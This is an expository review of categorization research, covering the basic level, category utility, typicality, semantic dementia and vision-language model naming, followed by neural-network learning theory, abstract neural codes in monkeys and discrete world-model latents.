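The sum is over all attributes f. P(c) is the proportion of things that belong to the category, P(f) is the proportion of things that have the attribute, and P(f|c) is the proportion of category members that have it. Suppose someone guesses that a thing has an attribute with a probability equal to the attribute's frequency. If they know the thing belongs to the category, they can expect to guess the sum of P(f|c)² attributes correctly, whereas they would expect the sum of P(f)² from the overall frequencies alone. Category utility is the difference between these sums, multiplied by P(c).

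We can also rewrite the first part of the formula:

P(c) P(f|c)² = P(f) × P(c|f) × P(f|c)

So category utility multiplies cue validity, P(c|f), by how reliably members of the category have the attribute. General categories have high cue validity, but their members don't reliably have the same attributes.

A worked example uses eight equally common objects. Each object shares one attribute with its whole superordinate category and three more with its basic category, and has one attribute of its own.

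| Basic category | Superordinate attribute | Basic attributes | Subordinates and their own attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw | Makes things | Teeth, blade, cuts | Hacksaw (metal frame); panel saw (wooden handle) |
| Hammer | Makes things | Heavy head, flat face, drives nails | Claw hammer (claw); ball-peen hammer (rounded end) |
| Trousers | You wear it | Two legs, belt loops, fly | Jeans (denim); suit trousers (crease) |
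| Shirt | You wear it | Sleeves, collar, covers the chest | Dress shirt (worn with a tie); flannel shirt (checks) |

There are 22 attributes in all. Without a category, the expected number of correct guesses is 2 × (½)² + 12 × (¼)² + 8 × (⅛)² = 1.375. For a saw, four attributes are certain and the two subordinate attributes each have a probability of ½, which gives 4 + 2 × (½)² = 4.5. Knowing that something is a saw therefore adds 3.125 correct guesses. A quarter of the objects are saws, so the category utility is 3.125/4, or about 0.78.

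| Category | Share of objects | Total cue validity | Correct guesses gained | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any object | 1 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool | ½ | 11 | 1.375 | 0.69 |
| Saw | ¼ | 5.5 | 3.125 | 0.78 |
| Hacksaw | ⅛ | 2.75 | 3.625 | 0.45 |

Cue validity is highest for the widest category and the gain in correct guesses is largest for the narrowest, but category utility is highest for saw, at the middle level. The middle level doesn't always have the highest category utility. If each basic category had only one attribute of its own instead of three, tool would score 0.44 and saw 0.41.

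The factor P(c) penalizes narrow categories, but it is only one way to represent cognitive economy. Another is to count bits, as we did for the coder. Identifying one of two superordinate categories takes 1 bit, one of four basic categories takes 2, and one of eight subordinate categories takes 3. The gain per bit is then 1.4 for tool, 1.6 for saw and 1.2 for hacksaw, so it is again highest at the basic level.

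### Experts

One participant in the 1976 study had been an aeroplane mechanic. He listed many more attributes for planes than other people did, and he pictured planes from underneath, with their engines. He distinguished several kinds of plane where most students had only one, although he still thought single- and twin-engine Cessnas were very similar.

Tanaka and Taylor (1991) compared experts' performance inside and outside their own field. In their own field, subordinate categories were as differentiated as basic ones. The experts used subordinate names as often as basic names, and categorized things as quickly at the subordinate level as at the basic level. Experienced birdwatchers, for example, called birds "robins" and "crows", but mostly called collies and labradors "dogs". These results suggest that experts gain a second useful level while keeping the basic one.

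Category utility has some difficulty explaining this. In the example above, each subordinate category would need at least 23 attributes of its own to score higher than a basic category. If we compare gains per bit instead, five are enough. The second measure seems more realistic, since birdwatchers can presumably prefer "robin" without knowing 23 things that are true only of robins. So the choice between the two measures matters for experts, although it made no difference for novices.

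The best level also depends on the set of objects. If the only objects under discussion are a hacksaw and a panel saw, "hacksaw" is more informative than "saw", which applies to both. Yet people in the naming experiment used basic names even when the other pictures included another member of the same basic category. They may have been following a habit, or seen no need to be specific because nobody was going to use the names to find a picture.

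The basic level also differs between cultures. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, a textbook chapter, reports that people in less industrialized societies seldom say the equivalent of "tree" or "bird", and use more specific words like "elm" and "finch" instead. Knowledge and interest therefore help determine which categories people prefer, but this doesn't make the categories arbitrary, because the birdwatchers were responding to real differences between birds that other people miss.

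### When the general level comes first

Rosch and colleagues suggested that people first recognize a thing as a chair and then infer that it is furniture. Later experiments with brief images seem to contradict this. Simon Thorpe and colleagues showed in 1996 that people can decide whether a photograph contains an animal after seeing it for 20 ms. In 2009, Marc Macé and colleagues used the same kind of task and found that people needed 40–65 ms longer to decide whether an animal was a bird or a dog than to decide whether a photograph contained an animal.

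The choice of wrong answers partly explains the difference. When the other photographs contained no animals, people in the 2009 study detected dogs as quickly as they detected animals in general. They were slower to detect dogs only when they had to reject other animals. In the 1976 experiment, every false name came from a different superordinate category, so nobody had to reject "table" for a picture of a chair. That made basic decisions easier than they might have been. The tasks also differ in that people in the rapid experiments look for one category over many trials, whereas Rosch's participants heard a new name each time.

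Semantic dementia provides separate evidence against the idea that recognition must start at the basic level. This progressive disease damages the anterior temporal lobes and destroys people's knowledge of what things are, usually starting with specific knowledge. John Hodges and colleagues followed one patient who at first named many pictures of birds correctly or confused them with other birds. He later called most of them "bird", and later still gave answers like "animal" or "horse". If he could recognize something as an animal only by first recognizing it as a dog or a bird, his knowledge of animals in general should not have outlasted his knowledge of dogs and birds.

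In 2007, Timothy Rogers and Karalyn Patterson proposed a way to reconcile these results. On their account, the brain represents each object as a pattern of activity, and similar objects have similar patterns. A name applies to a region of the space of patterns. "Animal" covers a large region, so a rough pattern is enough to place an object inside it, while "dog" covers a smaller region and needs a more precise pattern. But the patterns for dogs are close together and fairly far from those for other things, so a precise enough pattern activates "dog" strongly. People who have enough time and undamaged knowledge should therefore be fastest at the basic level. The account also predicts that healthy people will do better at the superordinate level if they have to answer very quickly, and Rogers and Patterson confirmed this.

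Suppose dogs are at 0 on a line, cats at 4 and cars at 20, and a listener names the category nearest to each pattern, which is shifted by an error with a standard deviation of 1. A pattern for a dog falls on the correct side of the boundary with cats, at 2, about 98% of the time. If the standard deviation rises to 4, this drops to 69%, not much better than guessing, but the pattern is still on the animal side of the boundary with cars 99.9% of the time. As imprecision grows, the specific category becomes unreliable before the general one, even though the system stores no hierarchy and its code has no separate states.

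Networks also tend to learn general distinctions before specific ones, but it is less clear whether children do. According to Noba, some researchers think infants learn superordinate categories first, but if so, it is puzzling that older children have such trouble with superordinate words.

### Graded members and gaps between categories

People agree that robins are better examples of birds than penguins are. Rosch and Mervis explained such judgements by family resemblance, the idea that an item is typical to the extent that it shares attributes with other members of its category and not with members of other categories. Robins fly, sing and nest in trees, like many other birds, while penguins do none of these things and swim like fish.

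As with triangles, these differences in typicality don't make the boundary vague. No living animal is halfway between a bird and a mammal, so even an atypical bird is clearly a bird.

Other categories have no such gap. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students to judge category membership for 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two sessions. The students consistently judged that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. For items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their answers between sessions. James Hampton found in 1979 that people only just counted sinks as kitchen utensils and only just excluded sponges, with no obvious break between members and non-members.

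These examples all come from superordinate categories, which fits Rosch's account, because members of those categories have little in common. But the boundaries between basic categories can be gradual too. In 1973 the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of containers that ranged from ordinary cups to wide bowls. People gradually switched from "cup" to "bowl" as the containers got wider, and they switched at narrower widths when they imagined food in the container. Real kitchens may have relatively few containers in the middle of this range, so people could treat cups and bowls as separate even if their concepts have no sharp boundaries.

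Rosch and colleagues argue that prototypes can keep categories discrete even when the attributes are continuous. Remembering cups as a typical cup and bowls as a typical bowl does exaggerate the difference between them, but resemblance to a prototype is still a matter of degree.

The level at which people recognize an object fastest can also vary within a single basic category. The 1976 paper predicts that people will identify a sufficiently odd object, such as a penguin or a beanbag chair, more quickly by its subordinate name, and Pierre Jolicoeur and colleagues confirmed this for atypical objects in 1984. The fastest level presumably changes gradually as members become less typical.

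### What vision-language models call things

A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt and produces text. It is trained on many descriptions written by people, so it could reproduce the human preference for basic-level names even if the reasons for that preference don't apply to it.

In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested two open models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo, on 28,250 photographs, 50 from each of 565 basic categories. They prompted the models to describe the main subject in as few words as possible. Llama's answers contained the basic category name 60% of the time and Molmo's 52%. Both models used basic names slightly more often for living things than for other objects, which they say is also true of people. In longer descriptions, the models showed no clear preference for any level.

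The paper concludes that the models prefer the basic level, as people do, but the scoring makes this uncertain. It checks only whether an answer contains the expected word. "Sports car" would count as basic because it contains "car", while a correct synonym or a plain mistake would count as an answer at another level. The paper treats 50% as the threshold for a preference, and Molmo barely exceeds it. Rosch's participants gave basic names more than 98% of the time, although the two figures aren't directly comparable.

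A second prompt told the models to name the relevant kind of expert, claim to be one, and then describe the image. Use of basic names fell to 54% for Llama and 49% for Molmo. Sawyer and colleagues interpret this as the shift that human experts show. However, the August 2025 revision of *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* adds that the expert prompts made the answers less accurate, so mistakes rather than more specific names may explain some of the fall.

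Leong and Lake used a similar method in *Prompting invokes expert-like downward shifts in multimodal models' conceptual hierarchies* and got mixed results. Prompts to act as an expert led OpenAI's GPT-4V to use more specific names, but had no such effect on the open model LLaVA. GPT-4V also sometimes became less specific outside the chosen field. When told to act as a bird expert, it called dogs "dog" more often than it did by default. Leong and Lake suggest that the model starts with a medium level of expertise, which a prompt can raise or lower.

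Human experts usually take years to learn to tell similar birds apart, but a prompt adds no knowledge of birds to the model. GPT-4V must already have been able to produce the specific names, so the shift is better evidence about which name it gives than about how it represents the bird. The same caution applies when a model gives a general name. In *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision–Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025) propose giving partial credit for answers that are correct but less specific, such as "conifer" when the expected label is "Norway spruce".

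Models and people can also give different examples of the same category. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) collected the subordinate examples that Italian speakers produced for 187 concrete words and compared them with the output of text and vision models. Agreement was low overall but varied between domains. The paper also notes that people often form subordinate names by combining words, as in "electric car". Speakers can keep adding modifiers, so the subordinate level has no fixed list of categories, even in a language with a limited vocabulary.

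All the models tested for basic-level names date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. A better test would use one set of images and record separately how often each model gives superordinate, basic, subordinate and wrong answers.

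## Small networks that learn abstract structure

People use general and specific names for the same thing, which suggests that the mind stores a taxonomy. In 1969, Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed a model of memory in which each concept is a node in a tree with separate levels built in. "Is a" links lead upwards, for example from canary to bird and from bird to animal. Each property sits at the highest node where it applies to everything below. If wings sit at the bird node, the system has to follow a link to confirm that a canary has wings, which takes time.

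*Conceptual Hierarchies in a Flat Attractor Network* (O'Connor, Cree and McRae, 2009) reviews the problems with organizing concepts in a strict tree. A knife can be a weapon, a tool or a utensil, but a strict tree allows each concept only one parent. The tree also does not explain why a carrot is a better example of a vegetable than a pumpkin. Collins and Loftus (1975) fixed both problems by allowing links between any two nodes and adding weights for typicality, but they did not explain how a mind acquires the links or their strengths.

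Neural networks offer an explanation because their weights are learned. Timothy Rogers and James McClelland described a network in 2004 whose input is an item, such as canary, and a relation, such as "can" or "has", and whose output is a list of properties. The network has no node for bird between its input and output, although "bird" and "canary" are among the outputs. When the researchers added noise to the weights or stopped training early, the network sometimes answered "bird" for a canary without answering "canary". People with semantic dementia similarly lose specific names first.

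### Vegetables without a vegetable node

O'Connor and colleagues built an attractor network to represent general and specific concepts in the same way. In an attractor network, units pass activity back and forth until the pattern settles. This one has 30 units for names and 2,349 units for properties, such as "has wings". The properties came from people's descriptions of 541 things, and the researchers removed descriptions that would have revealed the categories, such as "a vegetable".

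Every name, whether "carrot" or "vegetable", switches on three of the 30 name units. During training, "carrot" always came with the same properties, while "vegetable" came with the properties of 31 different vegetables, such as asparagus and broccoli, one per trial. Each vegetable appeared equally often, so nothing in the training marked some as more typical than others.

| Property | Activation for "vegetable" | Activation for "celery" |
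|---|---|---|
| Is edible | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Grows in gardens | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Is green | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Is eaten in salads | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Is crunchy | 0.28 | 0.96 |

The property activations for "celery" are nearly all on or off, but those for "vegetable" have intermediate values. The training procedure treats activations as probabilities, so an activation of 0.56 for "is green" reflects roughly the proportion of vegetables that are green. "Bird" has several activations above 0.85 because birds have so much in common. Generality in this network is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how similar the things that share a name are.

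To test whether the network had learned category membership, the researchers ranked all 541 things by how similar their patterns were to the pattern for each of 20 general names. If people had assigned 15 things to furniture, the 15 highest-ranked things counted as the network's furniture. Across all categories, 555 of the 611 memberships people had assigned (91%) fell within the cut-off. The network correctly included every item of clothing and every bird, and missed only the lamp among furniture, but it missed nine of 34 tools. A cat could belong to animal, mammal, pet and predator at once, which a strict tree does not allow.

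The network produced only the ranking. The researchers supplied the cut-off and the 20 names, so the set of concepts was discrete before training began. The experiment shows that concepts at different levels can have graded contents in a single layer, but it doesn't show how a network could find categories that nobody has named.

### Animals before canaries

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, simplified such networks until they could solve the equations of learning exactly. Their network has one input unit for each item, a hidden layer, and one output unit for each property. It is linear, so its prediction is

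ŷ = W₂W₁x

where x identifies the item and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. Learning starts from very small random weights and changes them gradually to reduce the squared error.

A slightly enlarged version of the paper's own example has four items and eight properties.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has eyes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
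| Has leaves | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard method called singular value decomposition rewrites this table as a sum of modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two go together. We can find s² by counting shared properties. A canary has three properties and shares two of them with the salmon. We add these numbers for the pattern that contrasts animals with plants, which gives s² = 3 + 2 = 5, and subtract them for the pattern that contrasts the canary with the salmon, which gives s² = 3 − 2 = 1.

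| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items together | + | + | + | + | √5 |
| Animals against plants | + | + | − | − | √5 |
| Canary against salmon | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak against rose | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 |

Saxe and colleagues show that the network learns each mode independently. If a is the strength of a mode in the network, starting from a small value ε, then

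a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/ε)

where τ is a constant that sets the overall speed of learning. This is an S-shaped curve that ends at s. The time it takes to come within ε of s is approximately

t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

Without the logarithm, the time would be proportional to 1/s, and the network would need √5, or about 2.2, times as long to learn to tell a canary from a salmon as to learn to tell animals from plants. The logarithm reduces this ratio to 2.0 when ε = 0.001, with times of 6.9τ and 3.4τ. The ratio approaches 2.2 as the initial weights shrink.

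Between these times, the network mistakenly raises its prediction that a salmon flies to nearly ½. The two strong modes each contribute ¼, and together they give the salmon the average value for the two animals, one of which flies. When the network learns the contrast between canary and salmon, that mode contributes −½ and the prediction returns to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to false beliefs that children hold without being taught them, such as that worms have bones.

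The learning curve can also look like a sequence of stages. A mode takes about 2.2τ/s to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength, however small the initial weights are, but smaller weights lengthen the wait before the rise. On a graph of all of training, the rise then looks like a jump. The mode's strength a still passes through every value between ε and s, so a sudden change in what a child or a network knows is weak evidence that its knowledge has separate states.

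The sequence depends on having a hidden layer. A network that connects items directly to properties learns every mode at about the same speed, whatever its singular value, and never goes through a period in which its prediction that salmon fly grows stronger. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* notes that a network with too few hidden units learns only the strongest modes. With two hidden units, the network in our example would learn only the categories of animals and plants. Like the coder with few bits, it would merge the canary and the salmon because merging them adds little error.

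### Graded members and missing categories

In these networks, each item has a position along each mode, and nothing marks it as inside or outside a category. Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality as its position along a mode. On an axis from birds to fish, the most typical birds lie at one end and the most typical fish at the other, and a rose lies near zero.

The same positions determine how far the network extends a new fact. If someone teaches it that canaries have property X, by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to X, its prediction for another item depends on how similar that item's hidden pattern is to the canary's. Early in training, the patterns for canary and salmon are almost identical, so the prediction for the salmon is close to 1. At the end of training, it is 0.38 for the salmon and zero for the oak. The paper links this narrowing to experiments in which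 older children extend new facts to fewer things.

The theory also identifies a case where a network either learns a category or doesn't. Suppose a category consists of K₀ items that tend to share K_f features, hidden in an environment of N₀ items and N_f features. Each of these features occurs with probability p in members and q elsewhere. The category's coherence is

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K₀K_f / √(N₀N_f)

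If a category's coherence, C, is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. If C is above 1, the network learns the category better as C increases. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of about 1.26 if p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, so the network can learn it. With only 35 of each, C would be 0.97 and the network wouldn't learn it. So a threshold can determine which concepts a network has, even when membership in each is graded.

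This theory does not easily explain the basic-level advantage. In an ordinary hierarchy, the broadest distinctions always have the largest singular values, so the network should learn animal before dog. Saxe and colleagues can give the middle level an advantage only by making basic categories so dissimilar that having a property of one makes a thing less likely than average to have the properties of another. They suggest that the basic-level advantage might arise in naming at a later age, which would not contradict the predicted order of early learning.

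The hierarchy in all these examples comes from the data. If the items form a ring, in which each one shares most of its properties with its neighbours, the modes are waves around the ring, and the waves with the fewest cycles are the strongest. For 360 hues, the first mode treats them all alike and the next two are a cosine and a sine, so the hidden position of hue θ is proportional to (cos θ, sin θ). The hues form a circle with no boundary between red and orange. The same learning rule that separated animals from plants preserves a continuum when the properties vary smoothly, even though each hue has its own input unit.

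### A read-out that transfers

A network that has learned about coloured shapes might represent colour in a way that is useful only for squares. To find out, a researcher can fit a linear read-out that separates red squares from blue squares, then test it on circles. If it works, the network represents colour in what neuroscientists call an abstract format. The read-out abstracts by ignoring the shape variable, but the network's activations can still record shape.

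A network with three units is enough to show what this requires. Let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue, let s be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let the activations be

h = (c, s, kcs)

The third unit responds to combinations of colour and shape, and k sets how strongly. The direction from blue to red is (2, 0, 2k) among squares and (2, 0, −2k) among circles. The cosine of the angle between these two directions, which measures how well they line up, is

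α = (1 − k²) / (1 + k²)

When k is 0, the four kinds of object lie at the corners of a flat square, α is 1, and a read-out for colour works equally well on both shapes. When k is 1, the four points are all equally far apart, α is 0, and a colour read-out fitted only to squares performs at chance on circles, although one fitted to both shapes would still work for colour.

An intermediate value of k gives a useful compromise. At k = 0.5, α is 0.6, and the read-out fitted to squares still classifies circles correctly if there is little noise. The third unit also lets a linear read-out group red squares with blue circles, which is impossible when the points form a flat square.

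### Hidden contexts in the monkey brain

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, applied this test to monkeys. In each trial a monkey saw one of four familiar images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a drink. After 50–70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without any signal, and later they changed back. Each set of rules is a context, which the monkeys had to infer. They did infer it, since after seeing one image under the new rules, they performed better than chance on images they had not yet seen since the switch.

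The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four. Context, action and reward are three of these divisions. For every division, they fitted a linear read-out to some of the conditions and tested it on the rest. For context, they might fit the read-out to rewarded trials and test it on unrewarded ones. They call the average test accuracy cross-condition generalization performance.

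Just before the brain responded to a new image, an ordinary read-out, fitted to all the conditions, could decode most of the 35 divisions of the previous trial. Very few passed the harder cross-condition test. Context and reward passed in all three areas. Action passed in the two prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, where an ordinary read-out could still decode it. After the image appeared, an ordinary read-out could decode context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex about 90% of the time, but cross-condition performance was at chance. Brain areas can therefore contain information about a variable without representing it in an abstract format, and the format can change within a single trial.

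Even the variables that passed did not form a perfectly regular grid. Averaged over all 35 divisions, ordinary read-outs were right 70–75% of the time before the image appeared, more often than a regular grid with the same cross-condition performance would allow. As in the three-unit example, some response to combinations makes more divisions possible and removes only part of the transfer.

Bernardi and colleagues also found that cross-condition performance for context was lower on trials where the monkey made a mistake, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and about 0.07 in the prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding did not fall significantly, and they take this difference as evidence that the geometry matters for behaviour. But ordinary decoding fell by 0.05–0.07 on average, about as much as cross-condition performance did in the prefrontal areas, and its estimates were much noisier. The data therefore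 don't show that the geometry changes on these trials while the information about context stays intact.

Researchers trained an artificial network to read handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and report whether each was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. There are 35 ways to split these eight digits into two groups of four. An ordinary read-out could decode all 35 from the network's last hidden layer, but only the two the network was trained to report passed the cross-condition test. So training a network to report particular variables can put those variables, and no others, into an abstract format.

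Odd and even are discrete values, as are the two contexts, so these experiments cannot show whether an abstract format works for a continuous variable. Position is a better test because it is continuous. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded hippocampal neurons while people chased virtual prey with a joystick. Single neurons responded to mixtures of the person's own position, the positions of prey and predator, and gaze direction.

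### Continuous variables from yes-or-no tasks

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found that a network's internal code becomes more continuous when the network is trained on enough different tasks, even though the answers it learns to give are discrete. They describe each stimulus by five continuous variables, which for a berry could include colour and shape.

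They first scrambled these variables with a separate network, which turned the five numbers into 500 activations, only about 4% of which were active for any given stimulus. The scrambled code kept the information, but read-outs fitted to one part of the range failed in the rest. A second network received this code and learned several yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task divided the five-dimensional space in two with a randomly oriented flat boundary, so it depended on a mixture of all five variables. The researchers then examined the 50 units just before the outputs.

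They measured generalization in two ways. First, they divided the range of stimuli into halves, fitted a linear classifier for a new yes-or-no task on 1,000 stimuli from one half, and tested it on 2,000 from the other. Second, they fitted a linear regression to recover the values of the variables from 4,000 stimuli in one half, and tested it on 1,000 from the other. The regression is the stricter test, because a code could preserve which side of a boundary a berry is on but lose its distance from that boundary.

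With one task, the activations collapsed onto a single line with two clumps, one for each answer. With eight tasks, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time on the half it was not trained on. With nine, the regression accounted for more than 80% of the variation (r² above 0.8). With ten, the activity along each output formed less distinct clumps and looked more continuous.

The reason is that the answers to the tasks overlap. If Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the directions of two cuts, each with length 1, the correlation between their answers is

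1 − (2/π) arccos(Aᵢ·Aⱼ) ≈ (2/π) Aᵢ·Aⱼ

The right-hand side is, up to a constant factor, the correlation the cuts would have if the network had to output exact distances from each boundary. The answers therefore vary mainly along five dimensions, one for each variable, however many tasks there are. A network can handle all the tasks by recovering those five dimensions, so learning tends to strengthen them.

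The experiment shows that many two-valued answers can produce an ordered code with far more than two values for each variable, which a linear read-out can use outside the range where it was fitted. The code need not be perfectly continuous, however. Nine flat cuts through the centre of a five-dimensional space divide it into 326 regions, and every stimulus in a region has the same nine answers. A network that fitted the answers perfectly could therefore give all the stimuli in a region the same output pattern. The r² doesn't rule out such a code. For five variables with bell-shaped distributions, a code that kept the direction from the centre but lost the distance could still reach an r² of about 0.9.

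The result also depends on which tasks the network learns. Johnston and Fusi divided the space into a grid of blocks and assigned each block a yes or no at random. Networks trained only on such tasks did not recover the five variables, since the variables are little help when neighbouring blocks have unrelated answers. But when training included 15 tasks with flat boundaries, the format remained strongly abstract even with more than 45 grid tasks alongside them. Moving the flat boundaries away from the centre made almost no difference. When each task gave answers for only half of the space, both measures needed 14 tasks.

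The method also worked on simple pictures of white shapes, with tasks that concerned only horizontal position, vertical position and size, three of the four variables of our coloured discs. The classifier transferred well and the regression moderately well. The researchers left out rotation because it is periodic, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works for hue or any other variable whose values form a circle.

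### Why alignment can rise and then fall

Johnston and Fusi studied networks after training, while Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the equations for how a network changes during training, again starting with a linear network. Their objects vary in two yes-or-no concepts, colour and shape, which gives four classes. They measured how well the direction for shape among red objects lines up with the direction for shape among blue ones. This measure is α from the three-unit example with colour and shape swapped, and the same equations apply to both.

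Alignment determines how well a probe transfers. If the separation between blue squares and blue circles is four times the standard deviation of the noise, a shape probe fitted to red objects misclassifies about 2% of blue ones when α is 1, 12% when α is 0.6, and 50% when α is 0.

The hidden layer has one component for shape and another for the combination of shape and colour, like the third unit above. If ν is the strength of the combination divided by the strength of shape, then

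α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

Each strength λ grows at the rate

dλ/dt = 2γλxy / (1 + γλ)²

where x and y measure how prominent the component is in the inputs and in the target outputs, and γ is a constant. In this model the read-out adjusts instantly to whatever the hidden layer contains, which is a simplification.

Suppose shape and the combination are equally prominent in the inputs, but shape is four times as prominent in the targets. Both strengths start small and equal, so α starts at 0. While they are small, the denominator is close to 1 and both grow exponentially, with shape's growth rate four times the combination's. By the time shape has grown 10,000-fold, the combination has grown only 10-fold, so ν is 0.001 and α is 0.998.

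Once shape is strong, the denominator slows its growth, and the combination begins to catch up. When both are large, the equation makes λ² increase in proportion to xy, so the ratio of the strengths settles at √¼, or ½. Alignment falls from almost 1 to ⅓. In general, its final value is

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ and ν_y are the same ratios in the inputs and targets. If the targets are clean labels for shape and colour, ν_y is 0 and α ends at 1, as earlier theories predicted. Targets that depend on combinations, as real ones often do, leave it lower.

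The initial weights affect the peak alignment but not the final value. Smaller initial weights give shape a longer head start, so alignment comes closer to 1 and stays there longer. With very small initial weights, training might stop before alignment starts to fall. Two researchers who train the same network on the same data for different lengths of time could therefore disagree about whether it represents shape in an abstract format.

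Extra layers also raise the final alignment when the targets are better aligned than the inputs. In our example, the final alignment rises from 0.33 with one hidden layer to 0.53 with six. It can't exceed 0.6, the alignment of the targets. Yang and colleagues trained small image networks that violate many of the theory's assumptions, and found the same effects of depth and initial weights.

The theory compares only the averages of four classes, so it doesn't describe what happens between them. A network with perfect alignment for red and blue could change smoothly from one to the other through purple, or it could jump halfway.

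Most real networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit. Yang and colleagues studied two such functions in very wide networks with one hidden layer: an S-shaped function called erf, and ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Applying either function cannot increase a positive alignment and generally reduces it. During training, the erf network behaves much like a linear one, but with ReLU the result depends more on the inputs. Clean labels, which guarantee an alignment of 1 in a linear network, guarantee it with ReLU only if shape is at least as prominent in the inputs as the combination.

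To test the weakening in large models, the researchers removed the nonlinear function from the processing block just before the activations they measured. In the vision model DINOv3, alignment for shape improved or stayed the same at every layer. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, alignment improved for all 18 concepts tested, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish translation. Probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

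## Models that code continuous scenes in discrete states

The activations of the small networks above could take any value. Some larger systems have a layer that can take only discrete states, because engineers got better results that way. Researchers have also reported finding discrete states in a network without such a layer. In both cases, the network often has to represent quantities that vary continuously, such as position.

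### Categorical latents in DreamerV2

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, an agent that learned to play 55 Atari games by practising entirely on such a model's predictions.

At each step, DreamerV2's encoder takes in the screen image and produces 32 lists of 32 probabilities. The model draws one class from each list and writes it as a one-hot code, with a 1 for the drawn class and a 0 for the other 31. Together, the codes represent the screen as a string of 1,024 zeros and ones, 32 of which are ones. Researchers call such variables categorical latents.

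The code has 32³² possible strings, or 160 bits, so it can describe a continuous quantity quite finely. Two of the lists are enough to distinguish 1,024 positions along a line. DreamerV2 is only partly discrete, because it also has a recurrent state, a list of continuous numbers that summarizes earlier steps. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes the same combination of discrete and continuous states in its successor, DreamerV3.

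Drawing a class creates a problem for training. Suppose the probabilities for three classes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model draws the first, so the output is (1, 0, 0). If a small change in a weight raises 0.7 to 0.71, the output will almost always stay the same. Its gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent has no direction to follow. DreamerV2 gets around this with a straight-through gradient:

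output = one-hot + p − stop(p)

Here p is the list of probabilities, and "stop" marks a quantity that the training software treats as a constant. The two copies of p cancel, so the output is still exactly (1, 0, 0). But the gradient is that of p, as if the output had risen by 0.01. This estimate is biased, but it works well enough in practice. The layer can therefore learn by adjusting continuous probabilities even though its outputs are discrete.

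Hafner and colleagues compared these latents with the previous version's Gaussian latents, which can take any value. The categorical latents did better on 42 games, worse on 8, and the same on 5. On a scale where 1 is the human world record and scores above the record count as 1, categorical latents averaged 0.25 and Gaussian ones 0.19.

The paper offers several hypotheses about the cause but does not test them. One is that a Gaussian can't represent two distinct outcomes. If a monster is equally likely to move to −1 or to 1, the Gaussian with the right mean and variance gives a 38% probability to positions between −0.5 and 0.5, where the monster never goes. A categorical variable can give each outcome a probability of ½. The other hypotheses are that sparse codes generalize better, that categorical variables are easier to train, and that they suit the abrupt events in Atari games, such as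 entering a new room. Only some of these are about discreteness. A mixture of two Gaussians is continuous and could also represent both of the monster's moves.

### Two ways to write the same code

Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, investigated where the advantage comes from. They used simple grid worlds in which an agent has to reach a goal, in one case by collecting a key and opening a door. They trained world models on a million steps of random movement, then compared the states each model predicted over 30 steps with those that occurred in the real environment.

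The discrete codes came from vector quantization. An encoder turns the image into several vectors and replaces each one with the nearest vector from a learned list. A decoder learns to rebuild the image from the replacements, which also trains the encoder and the list. The continuous codes came from an ordinary autoencoder, which has no replacement step.

Small world models were more accurate with discrete codes than with continuous ones, especially about events that were rare in the training data, such as picking up the key. Above a certain size, the models were equally accurate with either code. The continuous codes therefore contained the information the models needed, but small models could not make good use of it.

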